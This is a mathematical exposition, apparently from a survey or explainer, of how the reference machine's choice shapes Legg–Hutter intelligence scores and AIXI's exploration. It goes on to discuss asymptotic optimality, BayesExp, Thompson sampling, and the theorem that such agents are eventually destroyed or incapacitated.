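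Hibbard had already described a similar environment in December 2008, in an extended version of the 2009 paper (Hibbard 2008). It contains a table of AIXI's possible behavior in the first n steps, and gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps and some other agent a reward of 1. On a machine that favors this environment, the other agent could score higher than AIXI. Leike and Hutter need only AIXI's first action because the punishment in their environment is permanent.

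### Doing nothing with almost the highest score

According to the third corollary, for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ' under which π's intelligence score is within ε of the maximum. The proof again uses a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI's value match π's to within ε in every environment. In ξ' itself, AIXI's value is the maximum score and π's value is π's score, so the two scores differ by less than ε. For example, a policy of doing nothing can be rated almost the most intelligent.

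However, a policy can be close to the maximum without scoring high. A dogmatic prior lowers the scores of policies that deviate from π without raising π's own score. Suppose that under ξ, doing nothing scores 0.3 and the best policy scores 0.9 by acting at the first step. If 99 percent of the weight moves to punishing copies of the environments, the maximum falls to just above 0.3, while doing nothing still scores 0.3 because each copy treats an idle agent exactly as the original does.

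A different environment can bring the idle policy's score close to 1. It gives reward 1 as long as the agent does nothing and reward 0 forever once the agent acts. Leike and Hutter do not use this environment for their corollary, but we can use the mixing lemma to give it 99 percent of the weight too.

| Mixture | Do nothing | Best policy that acts at once | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
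| 99 percent punishing copies, 1 percent ξ | 0.3 | 0.009 | Between 0.3 and 0.306 |
| 99 percent reward for idleness, 1 percent ξ | 0.993 | 0.009 | Between 0.993 and 0.999 |

The same construction works for any computable deterministic policy, if the environment pays reward 1 for following that policy instead of for doing nothing.

### Any score for every policy

For any chosen score, a single machine can also give all policies nearly that score. Leike and Hutter do not state this result, but it follows directly from their mixing lemma.

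Let r be a rational number from 0 to 1. Let ρ be the environment that turns into heaven with probability r and into hell with probability 1 − r before the agent's first action. Every policy has value r in ρ. For a small rational δ > 0, the mixture ξ' = (1 − δ)ρ + δξ gives

Υ_ξ'(π) = (1 − δ) · r + δ · Υ_ξ(π),

which differs from r by less than δ. With r = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, every policy scores between 0.693 and 0.703. ∎

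The right choice of machine can therefore bring any policy's score arbitrarily close to any number from 0 to 1, though no policy scores exactly 0 or 1 on any machine. The result also holds for policies that choose at random and policies that no program can compute.

This blend of heaven and hell does not change the order of the policies. If AIXI scores 0.9 and the idle policy 0.3 under ξ, they score 0.702 and 0.696 under ξ'. The difference is a hundredth of what it was, but AIXI still scores higher and would still choose the same actions. So unless we know which machine was used, we cannot tell from a score of 0.7 whether an agent is AIXI or does nothing.

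Hibbard suggested in 2008 that it would be interesting to construct a machine on which all agents have almost the same score. His suggestion followed a related result for environments that have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent scores the average of the possible rewards. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) is the journal version of this work. The machine from the 2009 paper already gives all agents almost the same score if the reward in the favored environment μ is the same whatever the agent does. For agents with a finite lifetime, an indifference prior makes all scores exactly equal.

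### Reversing the order of two policies

The extra weight can change the order of two policies only if it goes to an environment that rewards them differently. A buddy environment, which rewards one policy and punishes the other, exists for any two deterministic policies that choose different actions after some history both can reach, as long as later rewards count. This reversal is not a published theorem either, but proving it takes only the mixing lemma and the proof about Pareto optimality.

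Suppose π and σ first part at step k, and let μ be π's buddy environment. The value of π in μ exceeds that of σ by g = Γₖ/Γ₁. Suppose σ leads by d under ξ. In the mixture ξ' = cμ + (1 − c)ξ, the lead of π over σ is

c · g − (1 − c) · d.

This is positive whenever c is greater than d/(g + d). Since g is positive, that bound is below 1, and we can choose a rational c between the two. ∎

The idle policy and the sensible one first differ at step 3, when the sensible one pulls a lever. With a discount rate of 0.9, g is 0.81. If the idle policy scores 0.3 under ξ and the sensible one 0.6, any buddy weight above 27 percent puts the idle policy ahead. At 30 percent, the idle policy scores about 0.48 and the sensible one about 0.45. If they first differed at step 100, g would be about 0.00003 and the buddy weight would have to exceed 99.99 percent.

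A buddy environment for σ can give σ the higher score in the same way. Two deterministic policies have equal scores on every machine if they never choose different actions at a history both can reach, or do so only when rewards no longer count. For policies that choose actions at random, a buddy that also checks the agent's earlier actions can reverse which policy scores higher, although its effect is usually smaller.

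However, choosing the machine cannot produce every possible ordering of a larger group of policies. Consider an agent that lives for two steps, takes a fixed first action, receives one of two percepts and then chooses A or B. It has four possible policies: always A, always B, and two that choose A after one percept and B after the other. In every environment, the values of the first two policies add up to the same total as the values of the last two, because each pair covers both actions after both percepts. The same is true of their intelligence scores, so "always A" and "always B" cannot both score higher than the other two policies, whichever machine is chosen.

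### Which scores are possible on one machine?

On a fixed machine, the scores of deterministic policies may have large gaps between them. Leike and Hutter show this with their example for the mixing lemma, 0.999ν + 0.001ξ, where starting with α almost certainly leads to heaven and starting with β almost certainly leads to hell. No deterministic policy scores from 0.001 to 0.999, and policies with the same first action differ in score by less than 0.001.

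Policies that choose at random fill this gap. One that starts with α with probability 0.7 scores between 0.699 and 0.701. To get an exact score s anywhere between the minimum and the maximum, an agent can decide once, at the start, whether to follow AIXI or the policy with the lowest score. The probability of following AIXI should be

p = (s − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

The average score is then s. But a policy is a rule that gives action probabilities for each history, so it cannot toss a coin in advance and remember the result. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proved that some policy has the same expected reward as the coin toss in every environment. At each step, this policy uses the actions so far to calculate the probability that each of the original policies produced them, then averages the original policies' action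 probabilities, weighted by these probabilities.

In the example with α and β, AIXI starts with α and the lowest-scoring policy starts with β. With p = 0.7, the combined policy takes α with probability 0.7. If it takes α, it follows AIXI from then on, because only AIXI could have produced that action. This differs from choosing between the two policies at random at every step. In an environment that rewards only repeating the first action, "always A" and "always B" both get the full reward, and so does their combination. An agent that chose between them at random at every step would often fail to repeat its first action.

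Random choice cannot extend the range of scores, because a combined policy never scores higher than the best of the policies it combines.

A computable policy with a long enough table of actions or action probabilities can come arbitrarily close to any possible score, including AIXI's. If rewards count forever, however, no computable policy scores exactly as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent even if it succeeds by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table, because the score measures only how well the agent performs.

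## Would requiring a simple or natural machine rule the constructions out?

One reply to these results is that AIXI only misbehaves on machines designed for that purpose. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and they hope the examples will guide the search for a natural one. But rejecting a machine because of how AIXI behaves on it doesn't help anyone choose a machine in advance. Choosing in advance takes a general requirement, such as simplicity, that excludes the bad machines without mentioning AIXI's behavior.

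### The cost of translating between machines

One possible requirement is that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine U can run each other's programs using few extra bits. This is meant to exclude machines that have very short programs for strange and complicated environments. The table gives upper bounds on the number of extra bits, taken from Leike and Hutter's paper except for the Gödel prior row, which is from Leike's thesis.

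| Bad machine | Extra bits to run its programs on U | Extra bits to run U's programs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself. It appears in every row because each bad machine is a modified version of U. The other terms are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the lifetime m, the policy π, the threshold ε and the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

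For "do nothing" and ε = 1/1024, both translations are short. The policy and the threshold take only a few bits to describe, so the program that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on U is little longer than a simulation of U with a check on each action. Translating in the other direction takes ten bits, as the table shows. That figure matches Leike's later version of the construction, which leaves the original mixture a weight of exactly ε. The 2015 proof leaves it ε/2, or 1/2048, so a machine built that way needs eleven bits.

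Even a limit of two extra bits would allow an inert agent. Suppose a machine runs programs that start with two ones without checks, and under all other programs punishes the agent for doing anything but staying idle. This machine gives a dogmatic prior with ε = 1/4, which is enough to keep an agent idle if it expects a value of 0.3 from doing nothing.

A realistic limit would have to be much looser than that. An interpreter for one everyday programming language, written in another, usually takes thousands of bits. A limit of 1,000 bits would therefore exclude many pairs of ordinary languages but still allow dogmatic machines with a threshold as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

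The requirement works better against the indifference prior. Describing a lifetime of a million steps takes only a few dozen bits, but each of U's programs becomes a million bits longer on the indifference machine. No machine that makes percepts independent of actions can make this increase much smaller. For example, suppose U has a 20-bit program for an environment that shows the agent its latest action. If U's programs are c bits longer on such a machine, the observations that match the agent's actions have a probability of at least 2^(−c−20). Since actions make no difference on this machine, each of the 2^m possible strings of observations in a lifetime of m steps must have at least that probability, whatever the agent does. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so c is at least m − 20. A limit of 1,000 extra bits therefore excludes such machines for any lifetime above 1,020 steps.

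The Gödel machine meets even a limit of zero in this direction, because it gives the same output as U for every program. It is harder than U to prove things about, but the lengths of its programs do not reflect that difficulty.

### Short on which machine?

Leike and Hutter themselves object that these requirements only move the problem to the choice of U. Someone who starts from the dogmatic machine can make the same comparison and find that U is close to it in both directions. U then looks like the modified machine, because turning the checks off takes ten extra bits. The dogmatic machine passes any test of closeness to the standard if it is itself the standard.

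In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a canonical universal machine. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more probable, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but no such distribution exists.

According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), agreeing on a natural machine is equivalent to agreeing on a natural way to encode information, which may sound easier but leaves the core problem in place.

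One could pick a common language such as C or Lisp. Neither was designed with AIXI in mind, and neither has a built-in penalty for acting rather than staying idle, so a bias as strong as the dogmatic prior's would be a surprising coincidence. This is a good reason to expect AIXI to behave better with such a language, but it is not a proof, because AIXI's choice depends on the combined weight of all the programs that reward or punish each action, and no algorithm can calculate that exactly.

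For prediction, the *Treatise* offers a practical remedy, which is to put existing knowledge in front of the new data. The choice of machine can determine the predictions only while there is little data. If the predictor is first given all scientific knowledge, the choice hardly affects what it predicts next.

A dogmatic agent that reads all of science while idle remains dogmatic, because nothing it reads changes the odds in favor of punishment for acting, which are 1,023 to 1 when ε = 1/1024. Reading about people who acted and came to no harm doesn't help either, because the punishment applies only to the agent's own actions.

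Its operators could instead choose its actions for the first 1,000 steps. The first positive reward it received after a non-idle action would refute every punishing copy. But another machine could start checking the agent's actions only at step 1,001. U's programs would still be ten bits longer on that machine, and the number of extra bits needed in the other direction would rise only by the few needed to specify the number 1,001. Forced training works only if it lasts until after the checks begin.

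### A test on one simple machine

Legg and Veness tried out a simple machine, though they used it to score agents rather than to supply an agent's prior. They based it on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol.

Each environment was a randomly generated program, with shorter programs more probable, as in a universal mixture. At every step, the program received the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. Its first output symbol set the reward, from −100 to 100, and the next was the observation. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent acting at random had an expected score of 0.

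Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps before responding to an action. They also discarded programs that lacked either an instruction to read input or one to write output. Almost 40 percent of the remaining programs had ten symbols or fewer. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

They compared six kinds of agent:

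- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignores its observations, and sometimes tries a random action.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and sampling possible futures.

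Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which needed far more computation. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores rose in the order of the list, from Random to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learned slowly. More planning consistently raised its score, but a longer context memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

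The results were qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, enlarged the observations, or swapped the order of reward and observation. Raising the limit on computing steps had no measurable effect, and discounting gave results like those for shorter episodes. They acknowledge that BF is a single data point, but they take some hope from its being the first and only machine they tried.

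The test supports the view that a machine chosen without bad intentions can rank agents sensibly. It is weaker evidence about AIXI with a prior from that machine, because none of the agents used BF programs as its prior. The variations tested also do not represent all small changes. For example, a few lines of code could add a check to all but one program in 1,024 that sets every reward to −100 after the agent first does anything other than idle. Any agent that tried another action early on would then receive close to −100 per step in nearly every environment. An agent that always idles would still score 0 on average, so it would move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

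### Equal weights for reward and punishment

Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a machine should have, and in 2021 Alexander and Hutter proposed a general requirement, of which the sign bit in the BF test is an example. Rewards now range from −1 to 1, and negative rewards are punishments. The dual of an environment is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the original agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual.

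Given a suitable way to encode histories, any universal machine can be made symmetric by adding one bit to the start of every program. This bit means either "positive" or "negative". If it means "positive", the machine runs the rest of the program as before. If it means "negative", the machine also reverses the signs of the rewards in the history that the program receives and in the program's output. Each program for an environment then has a counterpart of the same length for the dual environment.

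On a symmetric machine, swapping reward and punishment negates an agent's intelligence score. If an agent earns 0.4 in some environment, its dual earns −0.4 in the dual environment. Both environments have the same weight, so

Υ(dual of π) = Σ w(μ) · V(dual of π, μ) = −Σ w(dual of μ) · V(π, dual of μ) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. This applies to an agent that does nothing and to one that repeats any fixed action. Such an agent loses in the dual environment whatever it earns by luck in the original.

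Alexander and colleagues later proved that it is enough to require a score of 0 for every agent that is its own dual. An agent combined with its dual, each with a probability of one half, is its own dual and so scores 0. That score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so those scores must be opposites. The researchers consider this equivalence some justification for treating symmetry as desirable in its own right.

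Symmetry limits how far one can manipulate scores. An agent and its dual have opposite scores under a symmetric machine, so no such machine can give every policy a score near 0.7. But one can still put almost all the weight on an environment where every reward is 0. This environment is its own dual, so the machine can remain symmetric. All scores are then close to 0, and doing nothing is again almost as intelligent as the best policy.

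### Does symmetry prevent dogmatism?

The papers on symmetry do not discuss dogmatic priors. The following argument extends their condition and is not a published theorem. It assumes that the condition also applies to discounted values and to AIXI's whole class of environments, that the original mixture ξ is symmetric, and that the policy π ignores rewards, as a policy of doing nothing does.

The construction adds two copies of every environment. Both behave like the original as long as the agent follows π. If the agent deviates, one copy gives reward −1 forever and the other gives reward 1 forever. The original environments keep a fraction ε of their weight, and the rest is divided equally between the two kinds of copy. The new mixture is symmetric because the dual of a punishing copy is a rewarding copy with the same weight.

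Following π never changes the odds between the originals and the copies, for the same reason as before. After a deviation, the two kinds of copy have values of −1 and 1, which average to 0. Only the original environments contribute to the value of deviating, so it lies between −ε and ε. An agent that expects more than ε from following π will therefore follow it.

Symmetry does make it harder to keep the agent on a bad policy. With an ordinary dogmatic prior, the agent follows the policy even if it expects little more than the lowest possible reward. With symmetry, it follows the policy only if it expects more than about 0, the midpoint of the reward scale. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, an agent that expects 0.3 at every step from doing nothing will abandon that policy, because it now expects about 0.5 from deviating. But an agent that expects 0.6 from doing nothing will keep doing nothing,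 even if it could earn 0.9 by acting.

At the start, the expected reward from idling forever is 0, so the condition for obedience does not yet hold. The agent may still begin by idling, because it can observe the reward from idling before deciding whether to stop. Suppose idling is equally likely under ξ to give 0.3 at every step or −0.3 at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9 and ε = 1/1024, acting at once is worth at most about 0.001. Idling once and continuing only if the reward is 0.3 is worth about 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.135. If the first reward is 0.3, the agent idles forever.

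In an exercise, Alexander and Hutter ask the reader to show that a machine can also have a second symmetry, giving equal complexity to environments that differ only in how they label the actions. Such a machine cannot favor idleness over any other action at the first step, but it can punish the agent for ever changing its first action, since that rule is the same under any labels. The agent would then choose its first action by breaking a tie and repeat it for as long as it expected more than ε from doing so. This rule doesn't depend on rewards either, so a machine can have both symmetries and still be dogmatic.

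### The machine as background knowledge

One can choose a machine that gives the agent useful knowledge instead of looking for a neutral one. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favor environments with a logical structure. They suggest that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each problem's probability matches how often it occurs there. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. On this view, the simplest machine is easier to build but not necessarily the best.

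Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop this idea for prediction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They give a universal machine access to an archive of everything the predictor already knows, which they call its information vantage point. A program is then simple if it is short for someone with that archive. For example, a person who has memorized *Hamlet* can specify the whole play by its title, while someone without a copy needs the full text.

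They proved that a rival's advantage over this predictor is limited, up to a constant that depends on the machine, to the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the archive does not. They conclude that there is no need to worry about choosing the wrong machine, because the archive will contain a description of any better one available.

That conclusion does not carry over to AIXI's actions. A dogmatic machine can use the same archive, and it predicts as well as the original machine along π. For other sequences, the constant in the theorem grows by only about ten bits when ε = 1/1024. An agent could therefore do nothing even if it had access to all of science and predicted its observations as well as anyone could.

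The archive can help if the underlying machine is not dogmatic. Accurate descriptions of the world then become short, and adding a rule that punishes the agent for leaving π makes them longer. If that rule takes 30 bits, the punishing version has about a billionth of the weight of the accurate one. To use the machine this way, a designer needs accurate knowledge of both what the agent will observe and what its untried actions would do.

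### Does the agent make a mistake?

AIXI's behavior on a bad machine can also be defended as correct. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation optimally for its prior. Under a dogmatic prior, doing nothing can have the higher expected reward, as leaving the button alone did in the earlier example.

A rule that made every agent explore regardless of its beliefs would also cause problems. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations, and the only experiment that can distinguish them would destroy the world if one of them is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is. An agent that explored a fixed amount whatever its prior might run it even when the danger was real. From this point of view, AIXI's caution is a strength, and the fault lies in the choice of an unreasonable prior.

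This defense is right about the agent's reasoning, but with a suitable machine it applies equally to any of the three-step agent's 128 policies, including the one that always takes the worst action. The fact that an agent acts correctly by its own prior is therefore no reason to prefer it to the others.

The defense also leaves the designer with a problem the agent cannot solve later. In the physics example, people can judge the danger from what they know about similar experiments, but the odds in the dogmatic prior depend only on the ten bits the designer put in front of the unchecked programs.

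## Is there an agent or a standard of optimality that does not depend on the machine?

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on the reference machine, but AIXI does not meet it on any machine. A policy is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class. Some agents that explore more than AIXI achieve this on every reference machine. However, the standard guarantees nothing about performance over any finite number of steps, and an agent that meets it keeps trying actions that may destroy the agent.

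### The candidate standards

Let μ be the true environment and h the agent's history in it. The agent's shortfall after h is V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h), the best possible value from that point on minus the value of the agent's own policy π. Rewards the agent has already lost do not count. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality, which differ in how the shortfall must shrink. Leike also considers a form based on the expected shortfall.

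| Standard | What it requires | Why it fails or survives |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value from the first step | Fails: the agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Fails: every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Legg–Hutter score | Fails: the winner depends on the machine |
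| Sublinear regret | The average reward lost per step, compared with the best policy from the start, goes to zero | Fails where mistakes can be permanent |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 | Survives, but only for policies that choose at random |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected shortfall goes to zero | Survives: Thompson sampling has it |
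| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability 1 | Survives for some discount functions: BayesExp has it |

No agent can have sublinear regret in both of two opposite heaven-and-hell environments. Regret after m steps is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the agent takes α as its first action with probability p, its regret is p·m in the environment where α leads to hell and (1 − p)·m in the one where α leads to heaven. In at least one of them, its regret is therefore at least half of all possible reward for every m.

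In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof they cited covers only deterministic policies. In that proof, the action "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. At a discount rate of 0.9, three steps carry 27 percent of the remaining weight, so there must be a step T after which a strongly optimal policy never plays down three times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after step T, the third down in a row and every down that directly follows it give reward 1. The policy never reaches that third down, so it earns at most 1/2 per step, while switching to down for good would be worth at least 0.81.

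A randomized policy can avoid this problem. Suppose it plays down with probability t^(−1/4) at step t, which is 0.1 at step 10,000. The expected loss from future downs goes to zero. But runs of three downs keep occurring, because their probabilities (about 0.001 at step 10,000) add up to infinity. The policy therefore finds the hidden reward with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments under geometric or similar discounting. Inq also explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

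### AIXI stops exploring on every machine

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it is not, and extended the result to every prior fixed in advance. Choosing a better reference machine therefore does not make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal.

Leike gives a short version of the proof. In an environment μ, the agent starts at home, where staying gives reward 1/2. If it leaves at step t, it takes a detour that gives no reward and returns only when at most 1/t of the discount weight is left. At a discount rate of 0.9, a detour that starts at step 100 lasts 44 steps, and one that starts at step 10,000 lasts 88. Suppose AIXI left home infinitely often in μ.

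1. Whenever it is about to leave at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. At these moments the true value therefore goes to zero.
2. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its forecast at these moments also goes to zero.
3. Since μ is deterministic, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Staying home forever is worth 1/2 in μ, and hence at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture.
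4. AIXI follows the best policy in the mixture, so its forecast cannot fall below w(μ)/2. This contradicts step 2.

AIXI therefore leaves home only finitely often. Let T be a step after the end of its last detour, and let ν be an environment that matches μ up to step T but from then on gives reward 1 every time the agent leaves. AIXI never leaves after step T, so it sees the same percepts in ν as in μ and behaves the same way. It earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, and its shortfall stays at 1/2 forever. ∎

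This proof depends on the prior only through w(μ), which is positive on every machine. If w(μ) is 1/1024, staying home is always worth at least 1/2048 in the mixture, so after step 2,048 AIXI can leave home only if it overestimates what it will earn. AIXI eventually stops exploring whichever machine is used, though the machine affects when. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, in which the agent at some point judges that its current policy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worthwhile.

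This failure is milder than the one a dogmatic prior causes. The theorem guarantees only that each AIXI fails in some environment, and that environment has to change after that AIXI has stopped exploring. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from exploring at all, even in a two-armed bandit.

Cohen and colleagues work through a small example with an unremarkable prior. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 at some step i. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this never happening, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying action 1 at the very start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever give 1 falls to 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore never tries again,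 even if action 1 would give 1 from step 1,000 onward.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

An agent that is optimal in the long run must keep exploring, because a path to a reward may open long after the agent last explored. Each time, it must explore for a whole effective horizon, because otherwise it might never follow the path far enough to reach the reward.

Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp in 2013 by adding phases of exploration to AIXI. At each decision, the agent calculates how much it could expect to reduce its uncertainty about the environment over the coming effective horizon. If the most informative policy would reduce it by more than εₜ, a threshold that slowly falls to zero, the agent follows that policy for the whole horizon, whatever the reward. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

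The earlier lever example shows how AIXI and BayesExp differ. Both believe with probability 0.999 that the lever gives a reward only one time in ten, so AIXI takes the sure reward of 0.5 forever. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.0114 bits. When BayesExp's threshold is 0.01, its horizon is 44 steps. Pulling the lever 44 times would remove nearly all of that uncertainty, enough to exceed the threshold, so BayesExp does it. If the lever is as bad as expected, BayesExp gets about 18 fewer units of reward than AIXI over those steps. If the lever gives a reward nine times in ten, BayesExp finds out and pulls it from then on.

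Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal with any positive prior, provided that the effective horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than time. Cohen and colleagues explain intuitively that if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration phases become rarer and rarer.

The condition on the horizon matters because, as Lattimore and Hutter proved, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal with discount factors γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), whether or not a program can compute it. With these factors, half of the weight that remains at step 1,000 lies beyond step 2,000. An agent that explores properly at step 1,000 therefore spends about as many steps exploring as it has already taken, so its average value does not approach the optimum. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no program computes a deterministic weakly optimal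 policy under any discount function, since for each program some environment rewards doing the opposite of what it prescribes.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for what researchers now call bandit problems. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, with any positive prior and any discount function.

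Leike explains the result by sorting the environments that the agent might draw.

- Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment. Drawing one of them is harmless.
- Some promise more than the true environment can give. Acting on them brings disappointing rewards, which lower their weight.
- Some promise too little. Acting on them may teach the agent nothing, but whenever it draws a better environment, the rewards are higher than the pessimistic ones predicted.

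The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw good environments, and the misleading ones lose their influence. This argument is easy to make precise if all environments are deterministic. If some are stochastic, low rewards may be due to chance, and Leike's proof uses different statistical tools.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent acts on each environment it samples for a whole horizon. In Leike's counterexample, it repeatedly starts down a path that turns out to be worthless and takes another step along it when turning back would be better. At a discount rate of 0.9, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 each time, and this happens infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as weakly optimal, but Leike left open whether it is.

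Leike also showed that in a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, as long as the discount factors are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than time. An environment is recoverable if, whatever the agent did before step t, the highest expected value it can still achieve approaches, as t grows, what it would have been if the agent had acted optimally from the start.

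A constant discount rate fits these conditions badly. If the horizon stays at 44 steps, the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. With γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows from about 940 steps at step 10,000 to about 9,200 at step 1,000,000. This gives the agent more and more time to recover, while each phase of exploration takes up a shrinking share of the steps so far.

### How long can a dogmatic prior hold these agents?

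A dogmatic prior can keep a Thompson sampler on the policy π for a while, but not forever. As long as the agent follows π, the odds between the punishing environment and the original mixture stay fixed. AIXI compares expected values, so at fixed odds it keeps following π. A Thompson sampler draws environments repeatedly at these odds, so with probability 1 it eventually draws one without the punishment. With ε = 0.01, the chance is 1 in 101 per draw, so at 44 steps per draw the first such draw comes after about 4,400 steps on average. If the optimal policy in that environment departs from π, the agent leaves π, and the first positive reward after that rules out the punishing environment.

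BayesExp deviates from π once its uncertainty about the punishment exceeds a threshold. Suppose the agent is uncertain only about the punishment, one deviation would resolve that uncertainty, and the threshold at step t is 1/√t. With ε = 0.01, the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, so the agent deviates after about 156 steps, even though it is 99 percent sure that it will end up in hell. Leike and Hutter object to BayesExp in general because it has to take actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

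The machine's designer can make the delay as long as they like. With ε = 2⁻³⁰, Thompson sampling needs about 47 billion steps on average to draw an environment without the punishment, and BayesExp, under the same assumptions as before, waits more than 10¹⁵ steps. A machine can also put nearly all of the prior weight on the mixture ξ itself, which belongs to the class. Thompson sampling then draws ξ almost every time and acts like AIXI. As Leike points out, asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent that has it can be arbitrarily lazy first. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 percent of the discount weight at the start, and a bad machine can still largely determine what these agents do in those steps.

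### What exploration costs by the prior's own measure

If the prior is reasonable, extra exploration can be a waste. In one of Leike's examples, there are n possible bandits with n + 1 arms each. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other n arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one.

With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and a discount rate of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 0.01 per step. A Thompson sampler never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best arm in any bandit it might draw. Even if it drops each wrong arm after one pull, it tries about 50 of them on average before it finds the right one. Over 100 steps, the Bayesian agent loses 1 unit of reward and the Thompson sampler loses about 50. The Bayesian agent's expected discounted reward under the prior is 0.99, and the Thompson sampler's is about 0.10.

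Without discounting, the Thompson sampler makes up its early losses after about 5,000 steps. The Bayesian agent never finds the best arm, so it is not asymptotically optimal here. But at a discount rate of 0.9, the extra hundredth of reward from the best arm is too small to justify searching for it.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Each wrong arm in this bandit loses the agent one reward. In other environments a wrong action may end all future reward, and Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent cannot avoid such actions forever. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, including the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event will happen or the agent will lose the ability to cause it. They call losing the ability to destroy itself incapacitation, since an advanced agent that cannot even do that has lost much of its power to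 act.

The theorem rests on three conditions.

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance.
- The true environment contains no heaven: no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum of 1.
- An event counts as within reach only if some situation that an algorithm can recognize keeps recurring, and a fixed computable routine started there has at least some fixed chance of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

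For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

The proof first shows that the agent keeps trying every routine whose situation keeps recurring. Suppose it tries some one-step routine only seven times, although the situation for it keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one until the eighth try and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent's history fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it passes up a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, while its own value stays below 1 because there is no heaven. Its shortfall therefore does not shrink to zero, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to longer routines one step at a time.

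If each try has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000 tries, and the number of tries has no limit.

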